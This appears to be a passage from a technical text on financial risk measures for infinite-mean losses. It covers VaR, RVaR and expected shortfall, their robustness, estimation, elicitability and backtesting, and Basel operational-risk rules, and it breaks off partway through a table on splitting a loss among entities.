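Sometimes a decision-maker needs only to know which of two losses is worse. First-order stochastic dominance settles this when one loss's VaR is at least as high as the other's at every level. Chen and Wang observe that this comparison is always well defined for infinite-mean losses because it involves no expectations that could be infinite. The convex order, which compares how spread out two losses are, may fail because it relies on expected values of convex functions.

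Dominance still leaves many pairs of losses unranked. One such pair is the standing example and a Pareto loss with α = 0.9 and a minimum of $2 million. The second loss has the larger VaR at the 99% level ($334 million against $316 million) but the smaller VaR at 99.9% ($4,309 million against $5,623 million). The quantiles cross at about the 99.3% level, so neither loss dominates the other.

Chen and Wang's overtaking rule can rank some of these pairs. To compare two losses, it subtracts the second loss's quantile from the first's at each level and integrates the difference over all levels from 0 to 1. If the result is positive, the first loss ranks as worse. The user can first apply an increasing function to the quantiles, choosing a convex one to express risk aversion. The rule agrees with dominance whenever one loss dominates the other and their distributions differ.

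The rule is most useful when two losses have the same extreme tail. Suppose an insurer facing the loss in the standing example can buy reinsurance for the layer between $100 million and $200 million. The cover leaves the insurer better off in bad years and worse off, by the premium, in ordinary years, so neither choice dominates the other. The insurer's loss has an infinite mean with or without the reinsurance. But the difference between the quantiles with reinsurance and those without has a finite integral, equal to the premium minus the layer's expected payment of $1.87 million. Without an adjustment for risk aversion, the rule favours buying the cover at any premium below $1.87 million.

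The rule fails when the positive and negative differences both have infinite integrals. This happens with two Cauchy-distributed positions centred on zero when one has twice the spread of the other, because the wider one's expected losses and expected gains are both infinitely larger. The rule can also fail for non-negative losses if their quantiles cross infinitely often. If we compare a St. Petersburg payout with a Pareto loss that has α = 1 and a minimum of $1.44 (more exactly, 1/ln 2), the running total of the differences rises by about 9 cents and falls back to zero each time the exceedance probability halves. The total therefore never converges, and the rule gives no ranking.

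When two infinite-mean Pareto losses have different tail indices, the rule ranks the one with the smaller index α as worse, however large the other's minimum is. For example, a loss with α = 0.8 and a minimum of $1 million ranks as worse than one with α = 0.81 and a minimum of $1 billion, although its quantiles are larger only at exceedance probabilities below 10^(−194). Supervisors should not act on that ranking, so the rule is best used only for choices that leave the extreme tail unchanged, such as buying a limited layer of reinsurance.

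## Robustness: stability of the estimate and its limits

The calculations so far have mostly taken the loss distribution as known. In practice an analyst estimates it from recorded or simulated losses, and some of those may be wrong. Bernard, Pesenti and Vanduffel (2022), in *Robust Distortion Risk Measures*, warn that many risk measures are highly sensitive to changes in the loss distribution, which can contribute to bad decisions. VaR and RVaR are robust by the usual definition, and law-invariant coherent measures are not. But that definition covers only one kind of error, which is probably not the most serious kind when the mean is infinite.

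### Hampel's definition

Frank Hampel introduced qualitative robustness in 1971. An estimator is qualitatively robust if a small enough change in the distribution that generates the data changes the distribution of the estimate only slightly, in all sufficiently large samples.

Whether a change is small depends on how we measure the distance between two distributions. Cont and colleagues use the Lévy distance. Two distributions are within a distance d if we can turn one into the other by moving a share d of the probability anywhere and shifting every other loss by at most d. Replacing one case in a million with an arbitrarily large loss therefore changes the distribution by a distance of at most one in a million.

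Suppose a loss has a Pareto distribution with a minimum of $1 million, and α is 1.6 except in one case in a million, where it is 0.8. Compared with a loss where α is always 1.6, the 99% VaR is about $100 higher. The 99% ES rises from $47.4 million to infinity because the mean is now infinite.

### Which averages of quantiles are robust

Cont and colleagues study weighted averages of VaR over all levels. They begin with historical estimators, which apply the measure directly to the recorded losses without fitting a model. Such an estimator is robust at a given distribution if two conditions hold:

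- The weights are zero on some interval next to level 0 and on some interval next to level 1.
- If the measure puts a positive weight on a single level, as VaR does, the quantile does not jump at that level.

If the first condition fails, the estimator is not robust at any distribution for which the measure is finite.

VaR always meets the first condition and usually the second. It fails the second for the St. Petersburg payout at the 98.4375% level. The payout is at most $64 with exactly that probability, so the quantile jumps there from $64 to $128, and the estimate from a large sample is about equally likely to be either. RVaR puts no weight on any single level, so with p and q strictly between 0 and 1 it is robust at every distribution, including those with an infinite mean. Other smooth weightings are also robust if they are trimmed to zero near both ends.

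Ordinary spectral measures, including ES, are never robust. Robustness requires zero weight near level 1, but their weights never fall as losses get worse, so the weights would then be zero everywhere. Any subadditive weighted average of quantiles has weights that never fall, so it cannot be robust either. For finite-mean losses, a supervisor therefore has to choose between subadditivity and robustness. For an infinite-mean loss, any finite law-invariant measure that satisfies the other three coherence axioms has already lost subadditivity, so requiring robustness sacrifices no further axiom.

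In *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, Shapiro and Li (2026) show that no law-invariant coherent measure on an atomless space is robust. If a share ε of the probability moves to a loss of size κ, the measured risk is at least (1 − ε) times its old value plus εκ. However small ε is, this bound grows without limit as κ increases. The same conclusion follows from the earlier result that every such measure is at least the mean, because the mean is not robust.

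### What one added loss does

Cont and colleagues illustrate the difference with 1,000 loss scenarios for a derivatives portfolio of the bank Société Générale. The historical 99% VaR is $8.887 million and the 99% ES is $9.291 million. They then add one loss, vary its size, and recalculate both figures each time.

ES here is the average of the ten largest losses, so each extra $1 million on the added loss raises ES by about $0.1 million. An added loss of $20 million raises ES by about 12%, to $10.4 million, and one of $1 billion would raise it to $108 million. VaR moves only from the eleventh-largest original loss to the tenth-largest. Because the tenth-largest cannot exceed the average of the top ten, VaR rises by at most 4.5%, however large the added loss is.

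The sensitivity function describes this effect for large samples. It is the rate at which the measure changes as a small share ε of the probability moves to a loss of size z:

S(z) = limit of [ρ((1 − ε)F + εδ_z) − ρ(F)] / ε as ε falls to zero,

where F is the original distribution and δ_z stands for a certain loss of z. Dividing S(z) by the number of losses in the sample gives the approximate effect of adding one more. For z above VaR, the two functions are

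- VaR: S(z) = p / f(VaR_p), where f is the probability density of the loss;
- ES: S(z) = (z − p × VaR_p)/(1 − p) − ES_p.

The first does not depend on z, while the second rises without limit.

The effect of a single observation on a VaR estimate is bounded but can still be large. For a Pareto loss with tail index α, one more observation beyond a high VaR raises the estimate by a fraction of about 1/(αk), where k is the number of observations already beyond it. With α = 0.8, the increase is about 1.25% if k is 100 and 12.5% if k is 10.

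The next table shows what happens in the standing example when part of the probability moves to losses far beyond all the quantiles in the calculation. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Share of probability moved | VaR at 99% | RVaR from 95% to 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 316 | 286 |
| 0.01% | 320 | 299 |
| 0.05% | 337 | 373 |
| 0.09% | 355 | 642 |
| 0.2% | 417 | no limit |

Bad observations can move the 99% VaR estimate only a limited amount if they make up less than 1% of the data. For RVaR, the same holds only if their share is below 1 − q, which is 0.1% when q is 99.9%. If a supervisor raises q to 99.999% to include more of the tail, the share must be below 1 in 100,000.

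Robustness also depends on how the analyst estimates the measure, and people who call VaR robust usually mean the historical estimate. VaR estimated from a fitted normal distribution with mean zero is a fixed multiple of the standard deviation, so its sensitivity grows with the square of the added loss. Adding one loss of 20 standard deviations to 1,000 others raises this VaR by about 18%. Cont and colleagues therefore find that this VaR is more sensitive to large outliers than historical ES, whose sensitivity grows only linearly.

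### A definition that takes account of the tail

Krätschmer, Schied and Zähle (2012), in *Comparative and qualitative robustness for law-invariant risk measures*, object that Hampel's definition of robustness takes no account of tails by design. Every heavy-tailed distribution has bounded distributions arbitrarily close to it in Lévy distance. A robust risk measure must give nearly the same value to the heavy-tailed distribution and to bounded ones close enough to it, so it must be largely insensitive to the tail.

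They also consider the division into robust and non-robust measures artificial. The proportional-hazard measure with r = 1.5 supports this objection. It is not robust, because its weights reach zero only at level 1, but in the standing example, moving one case in a million to a loss of $1 trillion raises the measure's $6 million value by only about $10,000.

Krätschmer and colleagues propose a different distance, which is the sum of a distance similar to Lévy's and the difference between the two distributions' expected values of a weight function, such as the absolute size of the loss. Under this distance, moving one case in a million to $1 trillion is a large change for the Pareto loss with α = 1.6, because it raises the mean from $2.67 million to $3.67 million. The 99% ES rises from $47 million to $147 million, but this does not count against its robustness because the change in the distribution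 is also large.

They then grade measures with an index of qualitative robustness. If the weight function is the loss raised to the power k, the index is 1 divided by the infimum of the k at which the measure is robust. An infinite index corresponds to Hampel's robustness and an index of zero to full sensitivity to the tail. The highest index a law-invariant convex measure can have is 1, which both ES and the mean reach. The tail version of the proportional-hazard measure with r = 1/2, which El Methni and Stupfler use, has an index of 1/2.

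The index cannot show that ES is robust when the mean is infinite. Krätschmer and colleagues prove that no law-invariant convex measure is robust unless the weight function grows at least in proportion to the loss. Such a function has an infinite expected value for an infinite-mean loss, so the new distance is undefined. A square-root weight would have a finite expected value in the standing example, but it grows too slowly for any law-invariant convex measure to be robust. Because the definition assumes that α is above 1, a supervisor who does not know whether α is above or below 1 cannot use it.

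Wang, Xu and Ma (2021), in *Quantitative Statistical Robustness for Tail-Dependent Law Invariant Risk Measures*, derive explicit limits on how much errors in the data can change an estimate. One of the distances they use to measure these errors is the area between two distribution functions. An error of a given area can change the 99% ES by at most 100 times that area, and the example with the $1 trillion loss comes close to that limit. Like the earlier approach, this theory excludes infinite-mean losses, because the area between the distribution functions of such a loss and a loss of zero is infinite.

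### Robustness when firms respond to the rule

A risk measure may be stable for a fixed loss but unstable once firms choose their positions to reduce it. Embrechts, Schied and Wang (2018), in *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures*, consider a firm with a model X of its risks. The firm chooses the permitted position g(X) with the lowest measured risk. If the true risks are Z, the firm holds g(Z) instead. The measure is robust against optimisation if, for some optimal g, the measured risk of g(Z) approaches that of g(X) as Z approaches X.

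In their main setting, positions lie between a lower and an upper bound and must raise a minimum sum at market prices. Under weak conditions, VaR is not robust in this sense for any of the common distances. The firm does best by concentrating its large losses in an event with probability 1 − p, where they do not affect VaR. If the true probability of that event is even slightly higher, VaR jumps.

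In the running example, the cheapest way to bring the 99% VaR to zero is to insure every loss of up to $316 million and keep the larger ones. If the true chance of a loss above $316 million is 1.001% instead of 1%, the firm's actual VaR is $317 million.

Embrechts and colleagues give a numerical example with an exponentially distributed loss, whose tail is much lighter than a Pareto tail. The firm estimates the rate parameter at 1 and reduces its calculated 99% VaR to 0.77 by optimising. If the true rate is 0.999, the actual VaR is 4.61, the same as without optimising. When the firm minimises the 97.5% ES instead, the actual ES stays within about 0.5% of the calculated value even if the estimated rate is wrong by half. In simulations with exponential losses and Pareto losses (α = 5), larger samples reduce the gap between actual and calculated risk for ES but not for VaR.

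The paper first appeared in 2018, and the results above are from its 2021 revision. The August version, Embrechts, Schied and Wang (2019), covers three cases. If positions have no bounds, the firm can lower its VaR without limit by taking ever larger losses in the tail, so no optimal position exists. If the position must lie between zero and the original loss, or between zero and a fixed amount, an optimal position exists but VaR is not robust. ES is robust in all three cases under suitable assumptions.

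For unbounded positions, those assumptions include finite means. Embrechts and colleagues warn that without finite means, minimising ES may be as problematic as minimising VaR. Their theorem for bounded positions covers any continuously distributed risk that meets their regularity conditions, even one with an infinite mean. A reinsurer that sells only layers with a fixed limit could therefore minimise ES without this problem.

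The 2019 version covers only VaR and ES, and the main theorems of the 2021 revision also leave out RVaR. The insurance example suggests how RVaR would behave. The firm brings its RVaR between 95% and 99.9% to zero by insuring every loss of up to $5,623 million and keeping the larger ones. If the true chance of a larger loss is 0.11% instead of 0.1%, the actual RVaR is about $12 million. It does not jump, because a narrow range of levels has little weight in the average. But the firm still bears every loss above $5,623 million while holding almost no capital. Embrechts and colleagues treat robustness against optimisation as necessary but not sufficient for a good risk measure.

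A more cautious firm could try to avoid the problem with VaR by minimising the highest VaR among all models close to its own. In one special case this makes VaR robust, but the best position still combines a large loss with a small probability.

Shapiro and Li see coherent measures' lack of robustness as a reason to study non-convex ones, including for decisions made in stages. A plan is time-consistent if it is still optimal at each later stage. They show that if no alternative beats a plan in every outcome, one can choose later-stage measures that make the plan time-consistent, even if the original measure is not convex. This is weak support for non-convex measures, because the construction compares the plan with each alternative only in outcomes where the plan does at least as well. Under that comparison, a plan that costs $1 billion in 99% of cases and nothing otherwise would count as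 no worse than one that always costs $1 million.

### A stray loss and a wrong tail

Hampel's definition concerns a few wrong observations among many. An analyst can also have accurate data but the wrong model of the tail, and the estimate of a quantile far beyond the data is very sensitive to that error.

Suppose a second model matches the standing example up to the 99% VaR of $316 million, but has a tail index of 1.6 instead of 0.8 beyond it. The two models' probabilities of exceeding any given amount never differ by more than 0.25 percentage points, and a hundred years of data would contain on average only one loss in the region where they differ. Yet the 99.9% VaR is $5,623 million in the standing example and $1,334 million in the second model, and the 99.99% VaR is $100 billion in the standing example and $5.6 billion in the second model.

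The 99.9% VaR is robust at both distributions in Hampel's sense. But his definition doesn't specify how small a change in the distribution must be, or how large a sample the analyst needs. With 100 losses, the historical estimate of the 99.9% VaR is the largest of them, so one stray loss can replace it.

Fitting a Pareto tail makes the estimate much less sensitive to a stray loss. The usual estimate of 1/α is an average of logarithms, so an added loss affects it only in proportion to that loss's logarithm. If we add a $1 trillion loss to 1,000 typical ones from the standing example, the fitted 99.9% VaR rises by about 9%. However, the estimate is not robust to a wrong tail model, because it assumes that the tail continues beyond the data at the fitted rate. RVaR has the same weakness if q lies beyond the data, since most of its value then comes from levels just below q.

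### Whether the largest loss should count

The largest recorded loss should not affect the capital requirement if it is a typing error, but if it is real, it may be the most informative loss in the record. Suppose a supervisor considers the two tail models above equally likely and then observes the first loss beyond $316 million. The odds in favor of the heavier tail fall to 0.6 to 1 if that loss is $400 million, but rise to 8 to 1 if it is $10 billion and to 315 to 1 if it is $1 trillion. The historical 99% VaR would rise by the same amount in all three cases.

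Shapiro and Li note that some authors count the sensitivity of ES as an advantage because ES accounts for possible large losses. This is a good argument when the mean loss is finite, but when it is infinite, the sample ES does not converge to a finite value, so its response to a large loss is a poor guide to how much capital the firm needs.

Robustness has a practical advantage in a capital rule, though. If one recorded loss can multiply a firm's capital requirement, the firm has a strong reason to dispute the record. Two firms with similar risks may also face very different requirements. This concern underlies the legal case for robustness made by Steven Kou, Xianhua Peng and Chris Heyde.

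A supervisor can keep this advantage without discarding the evidence by choosing the tail model and the risk measure separately. Once someone has checked that a very large loss is genuine, it should influence the tail model. The supervisor can then apply VaR or RVaR to that model. A trillion-dollar loss would still raise the requirement, but only as far as it changed the tail model.

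## Estimating the measures and checking forecasts against outcomes

VaR and RVaR are finite for every loss distribution, but a supervisor has to estimate them from data and then check the estimates against outcomes. An infinite mean makes this only moderately harder at levels well within the data. At the annual 99.9% level of the bank capital rules, the estimate depends heavily on the tail index α, and outcomes provide very little evidence about whether the estimate was right.

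### Levels within the data

To estimate the 99% VaR from 1,000 losses, an analyst sorts them and takes roughly the tenth-largest. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how densely losses cluster around the quantile, not on their mean or variance. For a Pareto loss and a sample of n, its standard error as a fraction of VaR is about

√(p/(n(1 − p))) / α.

With 1,000 losses and p = 99%, this error is 39% for α = 0.8 and 20% for α = 1.6. It grows steadily as α falls, with no jump at α = 1. Kou and Peng (2014), in *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk*, quote Linton and Xiao, who say VaR has an advantage over ES because its large-sample theory is the same however thick the tail.

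The analyst can also estimate the uncertainty without assuming a Pareto tail. Each loss exceeds the true 99% VaR with probability 1%, so in about 94% of samples of 1,000 independent losses, between 5 and 16 losses exceed it. In those samples, the true VaR lies between the fifth-largest and the seventeenth-largest loss. For the standing example, with α = 0.8 and a minimum of $1 million, these two losses are typically about $820 million and $167 million. The range is wide, but the method is valid for any continuous loss distribution.

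Most of RVaR comes from quantiles just below the cut-off q, so the accuracy of its estimate depends on how many losses lie near and beyond q. With 10,000 losses from the standing example, the standard error is about 12% for VaR at 99%, 16% for RVaR between 95% and 99.9%, and 40% for VaR at 99.9%. If the supervisor raises q to 99.99%, it takes 100,000 losses to bring the standard error of RVaR down to 13%.

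Sample quantiles are unreliable at levels so high that the sample is expected to contain at most one loss beyond them. For example, the largest of 1,000 losses is a natural estimate of the 99.9% VaR. El Methni and Stupfler calculate that when α is just above 2, this loss is more than three times the true quantile in about 10% of samples. For α = 0.8, the same formula gives 34%, and in another 9% of samples the largest loss is less than a third of the true quantile.

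### Levels beyond the data

To estimate risk further into the tail, the analyst has to assume that the tail keeps its shape and estimate α. If losses above a threshold follow a Pareto distribution, the logarithm of the ratio of a loss to the threshold has mean 1/α. The Hill method therefore takes the k largest losses, X₁ ≥ X₂ ≥ … ≥ X_k, and estimates 1/α as the average of ln(X_j/X_k). Because it averages logarithms, it works whether or not the losses have a finite mean.

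The analyst has to choose k. According to Chen and Wang, the usual practice is to plot the estimate against k and look for a stretch where it hardly changes, often with k between 1% and 5% of the sample. The plot settles at about 0.847 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta but never settles for AT&T share prices. The method can mislead when the tail is not close to an exact power law, and it is sensitive to dependence between successive losses.

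The standard error of the estimated α is about α/√k. If the largest 50 of 1,000 losses give an estimate of 0.8, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.58 to 1.02, so the data do not rule out a finite mean. To exclude α = 1, the analyst would need about 62 tail losses if the estimate were 0.8 and about 311 if it were 0.9. If the tail is the top 5% of losses, the full sample must contain more than 1,200 losses in the first case and more than 6,200 in the second.

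The generalised Pareto method fits a distribution to the amounts by which losses exceed a threshold, usually by maximum likelihood. It estimates the scale of these excesses as well as α, so it fits a wider range of tails but estimates α less precisely. If 50 excesses give an estimate of 0.8 for α, the 95% interval is about 0.53 to 1.6. Such data are compatible with both an infinite ES and an ES less than three times VaR.

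An error in α matters more the further the analyst extrapolates. The table gives the 99.9% VaR in millions of dollars, first with the minimum loss fixed and then with the 95% VaR fixed at its value in the standing example.

| α | Minimum loss fixed at 1 | 95% VaR fixed at 42.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2,154 | 3,266 |
| 0.8 | 5,623 | 5,623 |
| 0.7 | 19,307 | 11,308 |

The highest figure is nine times the lowest when the minimum is fixed, and three and a half times the lowest when the 95% VaR is fixed instead. Fixing the 95% VaR is closer to what an analyst with a good sample does, because the data determine that quantile fairly well and the fitted tail starts there. When the analyst estimates the 99.9% VaR from the largest 50 of 1,000 losses by the Hill method, the 95% interval runs from $1.4 billion to $23 billion, a factor of about four in each direction. Even this interval assumes that the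 tail is exactly Pareto beyond the fiftieth-largest loss.

### Operational risk at banks

Banks have already tried to set capital with infinite-mean models. The Basel Committee's revised accord of 2004 introduced a capital requirement for operational risk, such as fraud and faulty systems. Banks could calculate the requirement with one of two simple formulas based on income or, under the Advanced Measurement Approach, with their own models. A bank using its own model had to hold capital at the 99.9% quantile of its annual losses. Garzon Rozo, Crook and More (2017), in *Modelling Operational Risk using Extreme Value and Skew t copulas*, point out that such a high quantile makes it critical to model extreme losses precisely. They add that the available data include only losses above a reporting threshold, so a model fitted without allowing for the threshold describes only the reported losses.

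The Committee had surveyed banks' losses to help calibrate the rules. In its 2002 survey, 89 banks supplied more than 47,000 losses in eight business lines, about 530 each on average. In July 2004 Moscadelli, in *The modelling of operational risk*, pooled the banks' losses within each line and compared conventional actuarial distributions with a generalised Pareto tail. The generalised Pareto model fitted the largest losses well. Its estimates of α ranged from 0.7 to 1.2, and six of the eight were below 1. Giacometti, Rachev and colleagues, in *Heavy-tailed distributional model for operational losses*, also reported results consistent with a tail index below 1.

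In *Infinite-mean models and the LDA for operational risk* (2006), Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin examined what such estimates imply for the loss distribution approach (LDA), in which a bank models the number of losses in a year and the size of each, then combines them into a distribution for the annual total. They raised problems with diversification and with the use of extreme value theory, and warned that a single loss could ruin a bank.

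Suppose a bank uses the LDA to model 100 independent losses a year, each Pareto with a minimum of $10,000. As with the pooled losses discussed earlier, the annual total is about 100 times as likely as a single loss to exceed a high amount. The 99.9% VaR of the annual total is therefore close to the 99.999% VaR of a single loss, which is $3.6 billion for α = 0.9, $17.8 billion for α = 0.8 and $139 billion for α = 0.7. With ten years of records, the bank would have 1,000 losses from which to estimate a quantile that one loss in 100,000 exceeds.

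Some of these figures exceed the value of most banks, but a bank cannot lose more than it is worth. Cirillo and Taleb (2016), in *Expected shortfall estimation for apparently infinite-mean models of operational risk*, use this upper bound to obtain a finite ES. Like the ES of any capped loss, the result depends on the bound.

The Basel Committee's consultation paper *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (March 2016) proposed abolishing the internal models. The Committee's reasons were that modelling operational risk for regulatory capital was "unduly complex", that the results varied excessively between banks, and that some banks held too little capital. It blamed the variation partly on the wide range of modelling practices and said that the variation had eroded confidence in capital ratios.

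The Committee adopted the change in December 2017. Its summary of the reforms, *Finalising Basel III* (2017), adds that the requirements had not covered some banks' losses in the financial crisis, and that internal models have difficulty predicting losses such as fines for misconduct. More generally, it says that banks have an incentive to use internal models to minimise their capital requirements. None of these reasons refers to infinite means. But when a change of 0.1 in α can multiply the requirement several times over, two banks that estimate it in good faith can easily reach very different figures, and a bank that wants a low figure has plenty of room to choose one.

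The replacement is a standard formula, the product of an income component and a loss multiplier. The income component is a measure of the bank's income that rises more than proportionately with its size. The multiplier reflects the bank's own losses over the past ten years and equals ln(e − 1 + r^0.8), where r is 15 times the average annual loss divided by the income component. If one enormous loss raised r from 1 to 100, the multiplier would rise from 1 to only 3.7. This makes the formula much more stable than the old models, but it no longer estimates a quantile of the bank's losses.

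The operational-risk rules used VaR, so banks could calculate a finite capital requirement even for business lines with an estimated α below 1, where ES would have been infinite. The Committee still dropped the rules because it judged the results too variable. This is the best practical evidence that a finite measure can fail as a capital rule if nobody can estimate it well enough.

### Scoring competing forecasts

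When two models give very different VaRs, a supervisor can compare them by penalizing each forecast according to the loss that follows and preferring the model with the lower average penalty. The expected penalty must be lowest when the forecast equals the true value of the risk measure. A measure is called elicitable if such a penalty, or score, exists. Squared error works for the mean and absolute error for the median.

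For VaR at level p, the usual score is the expected-penalty rule described earlier in connection with Lp-quantiles. For a forecast x and a loss y, the penalty is

p(y − x) if y > x, and (1 − p)(x − y) otherwise.

When the loss has an infinite mean, the expected score is infinite for every forecast, so a true forecast and an absurd one tie.

Taking logarithms of both the forecast and the loss solves the problem. The logarithm preserves the order of losses, so the quantile of the log loss is the log of the quantile, and the log of a Pareto loss has a finite mean of 1/α. A bounded increasing function also works in place of the logarithm. For non-negative losses, the supervisor can instead subtract py from the score, which doesn't affect the ranking of forecasts because py is the same for all of them. Fissler and Ziegel use this version, which equals −px if y > x and (1 − p)x − y otherwise, so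 it is bounded for any fixed forecast.

In the running example, the expected value of this reduced score at the 99% level is −8.65 for the true VaR of $316 million, −7.56 for a forecast of $100 million and −5.91 for one of $1 billion. The true VaR has the best (lowest) expected score, but individual scores vary a great deal. Its expected advantage over the $100 million forecast reaches two standard errors only after about 2,000 independent losses, or about 1,300 with the logarithmic score. If the forecasts concern annual losses, a single firm cannot collect that many.

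ES is not elicitable on its own. For example, a loss that is always $3 has an ES of $3 at the 50% level, and so does a loss that is $4 with probability 1/4, $2 with probability 1/4 and otherwise zero. Any valid score would therefore have its lowest expected value at $3 for each of them. If a fair coin decides which of the two losses applies, the expected score is the average of the two expected scores and again has its minimum at $3, but the ES of the resulting loss is $3.25.

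ES is elicitable together with VaR, meaning that a single score can rank pairs of VaR and ES forecasts. This does not help when the mean is infinite, because ES is then not finite. Kou and Peng point out that even when the mean is finite, one model can have a better joint score than another but a much worse ES forecast.

RVaR is not elicitable alone either, but Fissler and Ziegel prove that, under weak conditions, it is elicitable together with VaR at p and VaR at q. The result also holds for infinite-mean losses. The proof relates RVaR to the reduced score above. For a continuously distributed non-negative loss, the lowest expected score at level p is minus the contribution to the mean of losses up to VaR at p. Subtracting the lowest expected score at q from that at p therefore leaves the contribution of losses between the two quantiles, and dividing by q − p gives RVaR. In the standing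 example, the lowest expected scores at 95% and 99.9% are −4.46 and −18.49. Dividing their difference, 14.03, by 0.049 gives the $286 million found earlier.

Fissler and Ziegel also show that, under mild conditions, no valid score for the three numbers keeps its comparisons the same, up to a scale factor, when the unit of money changes. A model that scores better than another when a supervisor measures losses in dollars could therefore score worse in yen, a problem VaR does not have. The supervisor would have to fix the score and the currency before seeing any forecasts.

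### Kou and Peng's theorem and median shortfall

Kou and Peng ask which risk measures are elicitable by themselves and also satisfy five axioms, adapted from a theory of choice under uncertainty by the economist David Schmeidler. Two of them, monotonicity and law invariance, are familiar from earlier. The other three are:

- Comonotonic independence: suppose X, Y and Z always rise and fall together, and X has a lower measured risk than Y. Mixing each of them with Z in the same proportions does not change which is riskier.
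- Standardisation: the measured risk of a certain loss is a fixed positive multiple of that loss.
- Continuity: if we cap a loss and the matching gain at M, the measured risk approaches that of the original loss as M grows.

The measures that satisfy the axioms are the distortion measures described earlier, apart from the fixed multiple. Kou and Peng prove that only two kinds of them are elicitable: the mean, and VaR at some level. The main step generalises the coin argument. If a measure is elicitable and gives two distributions the same risk, it must give every mixture of them that risk too, and very few distortion measures meet this condition. The losses considered here do not have a finite mean, so VaR is the only elicitable measure of this kind that can be used for them.

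The theorem is a good argument for VaR only if the supervisor wants every property the theorem assumes. RVaR satisfies the five axioms and is excluded only because the theorem also requires a measure to be elicitable on its own. The Lp-quantiles introduced earlier are elicitable because they minimise an expected penalty, and for a suitable exponent they are finite for an infinite-mean loss. They are excluded because they violate comonotonic independence. That axiom seems reasonable for capital, but it is not obviously more important than having a measure that responds to the size of the largest losses.

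Kou and Peng state their result in terms of median shortfall, which is the median of the losses beyond VaR at level p. ES is the mean of those same losses. Moscadelli had earlier used the term for the median of losses beyond a fixed amount. Half of the worst 1 − p of cases lie beyond the median, so median shortfall at p equals VaR at level (1 + p)/2. In the standing example, the 95% VaR is $42.3 million and the 95% median shortfall is $100.6 million, which is the 97.5% VaR.

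For a Pareto loss, median shortfall is 2^(1/α) times VaR. The multiple grows as the tail gets heavier, from 1.5 for α = 1.6 to 2.4 for α = 0.8 and 3.2 for α = 0.6, but it is always finite. Kou and Peng recommend median shortfall over ES for bank capital, partly because ES can also miss a very large loss, since it can stay the same when the size of a possible loss grows and its probability shrinks in proportion.

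A supervisor who replaces VaR at 95% with median shortfall at 95% only raises the VaR level to 97.5%. Every property of VaR carries over, including its statistical error and its insensitivity to losses further out in the tail. The theorem also gives no reason to prefer one level of VaR over another. Median shortfall is probably easier to explain than VaR at 97.5%, though, because it describes a typical bad case rather than a threshold.

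### Counting exceedances

A supervisor with only one model to assess can backtest it, which means checking its past forecasts against what happened, by counting how often losses exceeded the forecast VaR. If the forecasts are right and losses are continuously distributed, the loss in each period exceeds VaR with probability 1 − p, independently of earlier periods, so the distribution of the count is known without any assumption about the tail. Paul Kupiec's 1995 test and the Basel Committee's traffic-light test for trading models both use this fact. With a daily VaR at 99%, a correct model produces an average of 2.5 exceedances in a year of 250 trading days.

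ES has no equally simple test. Kou and Peng know of no direct backtest for it, and suggest that this is because no statistic has a known distribution when only the ES forecast is assumed correct. The existing tests check the whole loss distribution or its whole tail, so they can reject a model whose ES forecast is right. RVaR has much the same problem, although a supervisor can count how often losses exceed each of its two end quantiles.

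A forecaster who knows nothing about the losses can still pass a test that counts exceedances. A firm that forecasts an enormous VaR in a randomly chosen 99% of periods, and zero in the rest, will have the right number of exceedances of a 99% VaR. The quantile score would penalise these forecasts heavily, which is a reason to use scores as well as counts.

For an annual VaR at 99.9%, the more serious problem is the lack of data. Losses exceed a correctly estimated VaR at this level once in a thousand years on average. Suppose a firm in the standing example reports its 99% VaR of $316 million as its 99.9% VaR, which is really $5,623 million. The true chance of an exceedance is 1% a year, ten times what the firm claims. A supervisor who rejects the model after any exceedance would have only a 9.6% chance of catching the error within ten years. Over 50 years the chance rises to 39%, but the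 same rule would also have a 4.9% chance of rejecting a correct model.

Pooling data across firms helps if their losses are independent. Ten years of data from 89 banks, the number in Moscadelli's study, make 890 bank-years. If the supervisor rejects the banks' models after four or more exceedances, correct models will be rejected about 1% of the time. If all the banks understate the probability of an exceedance tenfold, the test will detect it about 98% of the time. But the same scandal or software failure can hit many banks at once, and then 890 bank-years may contain little more information than ten years of data from one bank. A pooled test also cannot identify which bank's model is wrong.

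The supervisor could test an annual VaR at a lower level, such as 90%, or count exceedances among individual losses, which are far more numerous than years. Either test can show that a model fits ordinary losses badly. But neither can distinguish two models that agree on those losses and differ severalfold at the annual 99.9% level, as in the table of tail indices above.

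## What quantile and range measures leave out

VaR and RVaR are finite for infinite-mean losses only because they ignore the losses that make the mean infinite. This is the most serious objection to both. Ignoring these losses also gives a firm that holds capital against a quantile an incentive to lower its requirement by moving losses beyond that quantile.

### Losses beyond the cut-off

Four losses match the standing example up to its 99.9% VaR of $5,623 million and differ only beyond it. The first never exceeds that amount, and the other three continue with tail indices of 1.6, 0.8 and 0.5.

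| Tail beyond $5,623 million | VaR at 99% | RVaR from 95% to 99.9% | ES at 99% | ES at 99%, loss capped at $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No larger losses | 316 | 286 | 1,547 | 1,547 |
| α = 1.6 | 316 | 286 | 2,484 | 2,442 |
| α = 0.8 | 316 | 286 | infinite | 6,660 |
| α = 0.5 | 316 | 286 | infinite | 15,420 |

The loss exceeds $100 trillion about once in 2.5 million years with α = 0.8, and about once in 133,000 years with α = 0.5. VaR and RVaR are the same in both cases, and also for a loss that never exceeds $5.6 billion. *Conditional VaR for General Loss Distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) criticizes VaR in general for not showing how large the losses beyond it can be, and adds that it is biased towards optimism.

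ES is no better than VaR at telling the last two losses apart, since it is infinite for both, but it does separate them from the first two, which VaR and RVaR do not. An infinite ES also shows the supervisor that something is wrong, whereas an RVaR of $286 million looks like any other capital requirement. The ES of the capped loss ranks all four losses, although its size depends on the cap.

Even when ES is finite, it can miss a very large loss, as Kou and Peng point out. For example, a loss of $10 billion with a probability of one in 100,000 adds $10 million to a 99% ES, and so does a loss of $10 trillion with a probability of one in 100 million, because the expected losses are equal. VaR at 99% doesn't count either loss.

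### Dividing one loss among several entities

Suppose a firm faces the loss in the standing example and must hold its 99% VaR of $316 million. It sets up five entities, each subject to the same rule. Entity E pays the first $42.3 million (the 95% VaR) of every loss. The loss exceeds that amount with probability 5%, and the firm divides those cases into five separate events, each with probability 1%. A different entity pays the excess in each event.

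| Entity | Total loss at which it pays the excess | Its 99% VaR |
|---|---|---|
| A | above $316 million | 0 |
| B | $133 million to $316 million | 0 |
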